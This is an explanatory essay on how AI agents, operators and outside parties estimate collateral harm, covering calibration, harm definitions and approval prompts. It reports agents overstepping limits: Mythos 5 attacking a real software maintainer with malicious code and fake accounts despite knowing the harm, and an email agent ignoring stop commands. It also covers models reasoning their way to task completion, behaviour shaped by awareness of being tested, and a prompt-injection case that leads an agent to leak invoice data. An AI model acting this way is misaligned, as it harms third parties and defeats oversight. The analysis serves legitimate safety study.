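# Who Should Estimate Expected Harms When an AI Agent Weighs Benefits Against Collateral Costs

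## The parts of a harm estimate and who could supply them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for its task. Most of an agent's actions are harmless or easy to undo, but some risk collateral harm, which is unintended harm to people or property from an action that serves its purpose. For example, an agent might delete a file that somebody needed during a clean-up, or send a message containing private details to a stranger. Going ahead may still be right if the benefit is large and the harm is unlikely or mild, so somebody has to estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be. That could be the agent, the operator, or an outside party such as an evaluator, auditor,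 insurer, regulator or review board. Armies planning air strikes and doctors prescribing drugs have faced the same question for far longer, and they have divided the work among several parties.

### Deleting an old snapshot

Suppose an operator asks an agent to free storage space, and the agent finds an old snapshot, a saved copy of a disk from an earlier date. Deleting it would save $200 in storage fees but cause a $50,000 loss if some system still depends on it.

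Write B for the benefit, H for the loss and p for the probability that the snapshot is still in use. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful result times its severity, added up over all the results. Here there is only one bad result, so the expected harm is p × H and deletion is worth B − p × H. That comes to zero when

p = B / H = 200 / 50,000 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

This figure is the break-even probability. Deletion gains money on average below it and loses money above it. If an estimator puts p at 0.1%, the expected harm is $50 and deletion is worth +$150. If an estimator puts p at 2%, the expected harm is $1,000 and deletion is worth −$800. Once B and H are settled and the rule is to delete whenever the sum is positive, whoever supplies the probability in effect decides, even without giving an order.

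In conversation, people would call both estimates "very unlikely", and it takes a lot of evidence to tell them apart. After n trials without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/n (a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three). Showing that the rate is under 0.4% would therefore take 750 comparable deletions without a single loss.

However, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) prove in *Bellman Language Models* that a wrong estimate does harm only if a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. They illustrate this with failed software tests at Mozilla, which can signal either a real fault or a fluke. Dismissing a real fault wastes two developer-hours, backing out a good change wastes one, and passing the case to a person takes fifteen minutes either way. The choice that wastes the least time on average therefore changes when the probability of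 a real fault crosses 12.5% or 75%. Estimating 30% when the truth is 50% doesn't affect the decision, but estimating 80% when the truth is 70% means backing out a change that a person should have looked at. For the snapshot, mistaking 10% for 2% is harmless because the snapshot stays either way, but mistaking 2% for 0.1% costs $800 on average.

The snapshot calculation in the Mozilla case left out the option of asking somebody. Suppose a knowledgeable employee needs fifteen minutes to find out whether the snapshot is in use, at a cost of $20. Asking is then worth (1 − p) × 200 − 20, and it beats deleting outright once p exceeds about 0.04%, a tenth of the old break-even figure. The agent should ask at both 0.1% and 2%. Whoever estimates p still has power over the outcome, though, because an estimate of 0.01% would lead the agent to delete the snapshot before anyone hears about it.

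### Five tasks

The word "estimate" covers several jobs that different parties could do:

1. Supplying facts: which machines use the snapshot, when anyone last read it, who made it.
2. Estimating probabilities: how often a snapshot with those features turns out to be in use.
3. Estimating severity: what its loss would cost, and whether anyone could rebuild the data.
4. Setting weights and limits: how a customer's lost dollar counts against a saved one, and what chance of a large loss is too high whatever the benefit.
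5. Deciding: delete, leave or ask.

An estimator is whoever supplies the probability and the severity. The party that sets the limit or takes the decision may be someone else.

A probability alone is not enough to decide whether to act, because the decision also depends on both the cost of acting wrongly and the cost of holding back wrongly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) teaches this with small exercises in which a model must first say which costs are missing. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of occurring, acting costs 20 if it does not occur, and holding back costs 80 if it does. Acting then has an expected cost of 0.7 × 20 = 14 and holding back has an expected cost of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so acting is better.

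Some recent designs for agents already divide the work of estimating harm. In *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a layer of software between the agent and its tools multiplies the probability that a proposed action will fail by the severity of the failure. The probability comes from a score that the designers calibrated against past results. The severity comes from a fixed rating for each tool, scaled by the number of records or the sum of money involved. The rating is based on facts an auditor could check, such as whether the tool can write data or move money. The operator can set in advance a limit above which every action must be checked. In a simulation that gave several rules the same computing budget for checks, 14.75% of task runs ended with a serious side effect when the strictest checks went to the actions most likely to fail. The figure was 5.82% when actions were ranked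 by probability times severity. The simulation assumed how effective each check would be, so its results can be used to compare ways of allocating checks but not to forecast accident rates.

A limit on risk can block an action that expected harm alone would allow. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an action through only if its expected loss is no higher than the cost of holding back and the chance of a large loss stays under a separate ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.05%, the agent could not delete the snapshot if it estimated that chance at 0.1%, even though the sum comes out at +$150. Whose attitude to risk should set the ceiling is a question about values, which data on snapshots cannot answer.

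There is also evidence that language models do some of these jobs better than others, which is a practical reason to separate them. Vatsa and Eiers built a simulated coding task with known probabilities, asked a language model to estimate them, and let a standard optimisation algorithm choose the actions. The algorithm chose as well with the model's estimates as with the true probabilities, but the model did worse when it chose the actions itself.

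*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) also separates estimating from deciding. Eight models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either acted on each prediction or passed it to a person. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while the accuracy at which they switched from passing on to acting ranged from 53% to above 100%. The estimates and thresholds were largely unrelated. One model overestimated its accuracy but was still cautious, while another slightly underestimated its accuracy but acted boldly. Training one small model to calculate expected costs step by step taught it to apply the decision rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. It followed the rule almost perfectly when given an outside statistic on how accurate its prediction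 was likely to be. Without that statistic, it made up accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84%.

### What each candidate knows and gains

The agent has the most direct access to the facts. At every step, it can list the machines that use the snapshot and read the access log in seconds. It may miss facts that nobody wrote down, such as that the finance team restores from the snapshot once a year. It also has an incentive to estimate low, because developers train agents to complete tasks and a low estimate lets the task go ahead.

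The operator knows what the data are worth, which contracts cover them and whom to call. A person takes minutes at best to respond, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning. The operator's interest depends on who bears the loss. If the snapshot belongs to a customer and the operator would have to pay only $5,000 of the $50,000 loss, its private break-even probability rises from 0.4% to 4%. At p = 2%, deletion is then worth +$100 to the operator but still −$800 to everyone combined. An operator in that position can supply an honest probability and still reach the wrong answer because it understates the severity.

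An outside party knows the least about this disk, but it may have the best knowledge of disks in general. An insurer with claims from a thousand companies can say how often deletions go wrong, which no single operator could. It gains nothing from the freed space, though it may have other interests, depending on who pays it. A review board that considers cases one at a time is far too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. But outsiders can publish accident rates or a table of severities in advance, which the agent's software can look up instantly.

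Watching the agent is a poor substitute for such data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, conclude that an observer who sees only an agent's decisions and their results can only put upper and lower bounds on the harm the agent expects from a decision, even if the agent's picture of the consequences is accurate. An outside party that wants a single figure needs access to more than the agent's behaviour, or has to make its own estimate.

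### Worse than what?

All the calculations so far compare deleting the snapshot with leaving it alone. The size of the harm depends on this choice of comparison.

The most widely used account of harm in philosophy is counterfactual: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula, and in place of "without it" they put a default action that the analyst must name. For an action a in circumstances x with outcome y, and a default action ā, the harm is

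h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have had. P is the probability of y′ under the default, given what actually happened, and U measures how well off the person is. Cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero here and are covered by a matching formula for benefit. An action's expected harm, which can be calculated before anyone acts, is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make the agent more careful, they subtract the harm a second time, multiplied by a weight.

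Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of those it kills would have lived without it. Survival rates alone cannot distinguish the treatments because they are compatible with any rate of harm from zero to 20%.

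The paper's result about standard machine learning follows from this. Such methods train a system to maximise a score calculated from the circumstances, the action and the outcome, but not from what would have happened otherwise. A designer could patch the example by penalising deaths under Treatment 2 more heavily. But if the drugs act differently in a new population and Treatment 1 becomes the one that kills, the penalty falls on the wrong drug. Richens and colleagues prove that for every score of this kind, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the system choose a needlessly harmful action, provided that the person's welfare depends enough on outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less harm. Retraining on the same score after the change does not help. The theorem establishes that such changes exist, but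 not how common they are. Even without such a change, the avoidable harm can be large. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the effect by only 2%.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that the simple counterfactual test misses some harms. If a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him, the test implies that the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway, which seems wrong. Their definition requires that the person end up below a default level of welfare, roughly what she could reasonably expect, and that the action, compared with some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, they allow other facts to be held as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball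 killed nobody, the man would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm as the gap between the person's actual welfare and either the default level or the welfare under the alternative, whichever is lower. They apply this to the two treatments, with a cure as the default level. Treatment 2 now harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because it fails to save 20% and Treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of those. They also argue against using "no treatment" as the default action, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. If "do nothing" is the default, an agent that lets a disk fill up until a service crashes would also count as harming nobody.

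An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* answers that a question about harm must specify a default, much as a drug trial needs a control group, and that the default for a doctor with a duty to treat differs from that for a passer-by. It also gives a counterexample to the causal definition. An officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under the causal definition, one can hold the second sharpshooter's inaction fixed and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier, even though no rescue could have saved him.

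For an agent, the dispute has a dollar cost. In this example, p is 2%, the person who may suffer harm is the snapshot's owner, and the default action is to leave the snapshot alone.

| Situation | Expected harm of deleting, counterfactual | Expected harm of deleting, causal |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has a right to the snapshot and nothing else threatens it | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The owner has a right to it, but a faulty clean-up job would delete it tonight anyway | $0 | $1,000 |
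| The agreed storage period is over and the owner has no claim to the copy | $1,000 | $0 |

The second row repeats the cannonball example. In the third, the owner's default level of welfare no longer includes the snapshot, so losing it counts as a missed benefit. An analyst can make the two accounts agree by ignoring the clean-up job in the second case or by making "follow the storage agreement" the default action in the third. Either way, the verdict on deletion moves between −$800 and +$200 even though the probability that the snapshot is in use stays the same.

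Changing the baseline from one comparison to the next can also make harm rankings circular. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment. A doctor who switched whenever the new option left at most half of patients worse off than the current one could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if they had not been treated. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average welfare under each option, which always gives a consistent ranking. Measuring every option against one fixed default also prevents the circularity.

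*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, so nobody can directly score a policy on the counterfactual harm it caused. A rejoinder in the same debate (2024) argues that, under the assumptions its opponents use, analyses with and without counterfactuals always agree on whether a treatment is harmful. For the snapshot, this is a reason to ask estimators about events that somebody can later observe, such as how often a deletion leads to a reported loss within a month. Comparing their stated probabilities with records of those events is the only way to test the estimates.

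The baseline depends on what the owner has a right to expect, so it belongs with the weights and limits. The operator or an outside party can write it down before the agent starts work. An agent free to choose its own baseline could report an expected harm of $1,000 as zero, even if every probability it gave was correct.

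## The agent estimates the harm of its own action

Even if somebody else has fixed the baseline, the agent can still supply the facts, the probability and the severity. It makes sense to let it do so because it has access to the facts and to its own plans, while an outsider who sees only the delete command has neither. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem when it built software to check its coding agent's commands. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results those commands return. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the agent can see any list it took the name from, but the checker cannot determine whether the name came from a list or was made up, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges.

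The agent can also estimate harm quickly. If it takes 200 actions overnight, a person who spent fifteen minutes assessing each one would need 50 hours. The agent needs seconds, and it can revise its estimate whenever a command returns something unexpected. Vatsa and Eiers found in a simulated coding task that language models can be good at this.

### What developers tell their agents to weigh

Developers already expect agents to make these estimates. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and act, favours judgment over strict rules. Anthropic therefore gives Claude considerations to weigh, including a harm's probability, severity and reversibility, and the number of people affected. On long tasks, where waiting for a person wastes time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as posting a question and doing reversible work in the meantime.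 It should be especially careful before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Anthropic also warns Claude against reasoning towards conclusions that would let it finish the task, and against deciding too readily that a situation is unreal.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal, such as deleting all the files when asked to clean up a desktop, from pursuing the right goal badly, such as understanding a medical question but giving the wrong dose. To avoid misreadings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. To limit harm from poor execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within its bounds. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in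 the details of vague instructions themselves while controlling side effects.

Neither company tells its agent what chance of a $50,000 loss is too high when the benefit is $200. The agent estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and often also decides whether the risk is worrying enough to ask somebody.

### Mistakes about how far an action reaches

Engineers call everything an action can damage its "blast radius". Anthropic lists misjudging it as one of four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may believe that a resource is only for testing when other people share it, or that a branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) is its own when it belongs to somebody else. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar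 name and tried to delete it. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Asking the agent for a probability does little to catch such mistakes, because the false belief that makes the action look useful also makes it look safe. An agent that wrongly believes a colleague's job is the user's will estimate a near-zero chance of harming a colleague.

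In other cases the agent reads the evidence correctly but does not know how strongly it shows that deletion is safe. Suppose the access log shows that nobody has read the snapshot for 90 days. Perhaps one such snapshot in a thousand is still in use at a company where every system reads its data weekly, but it might be one in fifty at a company whose finance team restores old data once a year. The log looks the same at both companies, but the expected harm of deletion is $50 at the first and $1,000 at the second. The operator is more likely than the agent to know which kind of company this is.

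### How well agents predict their own success

Researchers have measured how accurately models judge their own work, mostly by asking them how likely they are to complete a task. Kaddour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for this estimate before, during and after the work. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after the agent had reviewed its work, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Agents were best calibrated when the researchers told them to look for bugs.

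*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident. Most could still tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Some models, but not all, became less overconfident after seeing records of their own failures.

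An estimator that is consistently overconfident can still be useful. If harm occurred in only 22% of the hundreds of past cases where an agent estimated 77%, anyone with the records can correct its estimates. The agent ranks its actions by risk, and someone else converts the ranking into probabilities. The correction may stop working when the developer replaces the model or the operator gives the agent a different kind of task.

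However, an agent that accurately predicts whether it will finish a task may not accurately predict harm, because it can finish the task and still cause harm. For example, it could free the disk space by deleting the finance team's only copy of some data.

Studies disagree about whether models act on their estimates. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that models' decisions about taking on work were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came from bad estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found little relation between how accurate models thought they were and when they handed a decision to a person. Better estimates would be enough to improve conduct if Barkan and her co-authors are right, but if the second result is more typical, someone also has to control how models act on their estimates.

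### Choosing the plan with the luckiest estimate

An agent whose estimates are right on average will still tend to overrate the plan it chooses. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in a 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose that the agent thinks of ten ways to free disk space, and that the benefit of each exactly equals its expected harm, so each is really worth 0. The agent's estimate of each plan's value contains an independent random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the plan with the highest one, and the average of the highest of ten such errors is

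E[max(ε₁, …, ε₁₀)] = ∫ 10 x φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54.

φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. The factor 10 appears because any of the ten errors could be the highest, and the ninth power appears because the other nine must all fall below it. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two plans and 2.51 with a hundred. If the standard deviation is $200, the best-looking of ten worthless plans appears to be worth $308 on average.

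An agent's estimate of a plan's overall value can be too high because the agent overrated the benefit or missed a danger. The agent is more likely to choose plans whose dangers it has missed, because they look better than they are.

Now suppose that a second estimator, no more skilled than the agent, values only the chosen plan. Its error is a new random draw that did not affect the choice, so it averages zero. For example, suppose that each of the ten plans would actually lose $100, and that estimates have the same $200 standard deviation. A single plan looks profitable to one estimator 31% of the time. At least one of the ten looks profitable to the agent 97.5% of the time, so the agent nearly always goes ahead with a plan that loses money. If the second estimator must also find the chosen plan profitable, the agent goes ahead only 30% of the time.

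This protection depends on the second estimator making different mistakes from the agent's, and on the agent not being able to resubmit different plans until one passes. If the second estimator's errors about a plan have a correlation of 0.6 with the agent's, it will overrate the chosen plan by 0.6 × 1.54, or 0.92 standard deviations. A copy of the same model that reads the same files may well repeat many of the agent's errors. If the agent can keep submitting plans whose benefits it thinks exceed their harms, the chance that a plan with greater harms than benefits passes rises from 30% to 63%.

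The agent can apply Smith and Winkler's own remedy by itself. The agent should move every estimate towards the average value of such plans. The noisier its estimates are, the further it should move them. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, it should move each estimate halfway. A plan chosen on these adjusted figures is worth, on average, what the agent expects. But the agent has to know how large its errors usually are, and overconfident agents underestimate them. Somebody with records of past estimates and outcomes could tell the agent how large its errors usually are.

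### When the estimate does not govern the action

A more serious kind of failure occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. A model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gave models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they were capable of. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Its security team discovered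 the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers.

During that run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They took the summary of past work that it was relying on just before it submitted the code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some trials they let the model carry on for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its commands. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the attack. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, 225 for each model.

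With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing the attack as continuing. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. An agent like this could tell its operator that the snapshot was in use and then delete it.

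Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued in situations where they answered that a real person would be harmed. Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and conduct.

One explanation is that the models often made no estimate while they were working. Depending on the model, they mentioned harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. If that is the whole problem, an operator could require the agent to write down an estimate before each risky step.

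But there is also evidence that the estimates were biased. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, found in 90% of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another, found in 26%, was that other ways into the network looked blocked, so this one had to be part of the exercise. Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, though it was the actual date. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model complete its task, though they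 had no access to training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

The bias also grew during the work. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, the answer that the maintainer was simulated became more common in later turns, even with all 16 clarifications in place. This resembles the growing overconfidence that Barkan et al. measured on long tasks. The growing bias is a reason to get an estimate before the agent has put much work into a plan, and from somebody who has not been following the agent's reasoning. For a similar reason, Anthropic hides its coding agent's explanations from the software that checks its commands.

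Better estimates would help less in the three runs where Mythos 5 ignored an explicit prohibition. In such cases, something outside the agent must be able to stop the action. A separate question to the same model could serve as an alarm if software acted on the answer, but it would have worked poorly in the original incident because Mythos 5 usually answered incorrectly without several clarifications.

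How far these results apply to ordinary work is uncertain. The tests all involved cybersecurity challenges, in which models may reasonably expect some targets to be simulated, and the replays ran with cyber safeguards off. However, in September 2026 Anthropic reported similar behaviour in separate incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. All of this can happen without an agent misreporting harm on purpose, which would be a further problem.

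### Can training fix self-assessment?

One reply is that these faults belong to particular models and that training will remove them. A larger evaluation by AISI gives this some support. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges several times each, counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at why models held back.

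| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
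| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and the newer model usually gave the right reason for holding back. But a low rate doesn't always reflect good judgment. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into practical obstacles, and OpenAI's later, more capable models had higher rates. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

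The later Anthropic models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a similar trend in Anthropic's own audits, where the share of transcripts in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a model's choices rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how that awareness changes behaviour. The constitution advises Claude "to behave as if the consequences may be real", but audits that a model recognises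 cannot show whether it follows this advice.

Developers can also train models to state better probabilities. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that the usual reward for correct answers treats a lucky guess like a well-founded answer, which can make calibration worse. They subtract a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is really right with probability c, the average penalty is

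c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = c(1 − c) + (q − c)²,

which is smallest when q = c. Honest confidence therefore earns the highest reward. For an agent that succeeds 22% of the time, claiming 77% adds 0.55², or about 0.30, to the average penalty. In their experiments on question answering, this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

The same penalty is much less effective at correcting estimates of rare harms. If 0.4% of deletions cause a loss, an agent that always puts the chance at zero receives an extra penalty of only 0.004², or 0.000016, per deletion. The error would barely affect training, although an error of that size can decide whether the agent deletes the snapshot. A logarithmic penalty punishes false certainty more heavily, but the agent still needs examples of losses to learn from. Only about one deletion in 250 causes a loss, and the developer learns of some losses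 months later or not at all.

Training a model to use probabilities does not necessarily teach it the correct probabilities, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found with the small model they trained. Training also cannot supply facts about a particular company that nobody wrote down, though a well-calibrated agent should at least be less confident when it lacks them.

An agent can also estimate harm more accurately without behaving better. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 gave more accurate answers about the harm but attacked at the same rate. To find out whether training has connected an agent's estimates to its actions, a developer could vary the evidence of harm and check whether both change together. Opus 5.5 stopped attacking in AISI's replays, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation, so the developer would need to run this check in situations the agent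 does not take for tests.

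## The user or operator approves each action

If the agent's estimate of harm is unreliable, the usual safeguard is to make the agent stop and ask a person. That person has to judge how likely and how bad the harm is, and decide whether to allow the action, usually within seconds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 15 agent systems, most of which ask for approval of one command or call at a time.

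### What a permission prompt shows

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent proposes the command `npm test`, which runs a software project's tests. The software around the agent holds the command back and shows it to the user with a one-line description ("Run the test suite"). The user can approve this one run, approve it along with all future commands that start the same way, approve it and let a classifier check later actions, or refuse.

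The agent writes both the command and the description, so its mistakes carry over into the approval prompt. An agent that has mistaken a colleague's job for the user's will describe the command as cancelling the user's job. The problem is worse if an attacker has taken control of the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

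A user who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files, and 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code the script contains. In the snapshot example, the prompt would show a deletion command with an identifier such as "snap-0412", but not the $50,000 or the finance team's yearly restore.

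Sometimes an action is harmful because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

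To see whether better prompts would help, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
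| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

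Reviewers were not asked to estimate the chance of harm in any version, and Claude Code users aren't either. A user who is certain the snapshot is unused gives the same answer as one who puts the risk at 0.3%. So even with thousands of recorded approvals, an operator cannot check whether anyone's probabilities were calibrated.

An approval requirement also protects nobody unless software enforces it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. It continued after she sent stop commands from her phone and stopped only when she shut the process down. In Claude Code, the software around the model enforces the permission rules, so they still apply if the model loses track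 of them.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts by default with a classifier, a second model that checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the evidence behind the change. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

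The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed. If they had reviewed only what the classifier let through, they would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. An agent that takes 200 actions in a night would reach its fiftieth prompt a quarter of the way through.

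People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, but that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9%. The planted commands are better evidence, because every tester should have refused them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.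 The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Both results come from the company that sells the product, which had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database is at risk might review actions more carefully.

The real sessions avoid that problem but have others. A model graded them and may have made mistakes. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, for example, serious harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, which reverses the order. Still, the experiment and the session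 comparison both favour the classifier, and they have different weaknesses.

Independent studies have found higher catch rates than Anthropic's. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the simplest prompt. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who reviewed every action of a simulated assistant blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. But half of the requests in the first study were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 actions in the second went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work. People probably catch a smaller share of dangerous actions when such actions are rare, so the catch rate in ordinary work is likely to be nearer Anthropic's figure than the other two.

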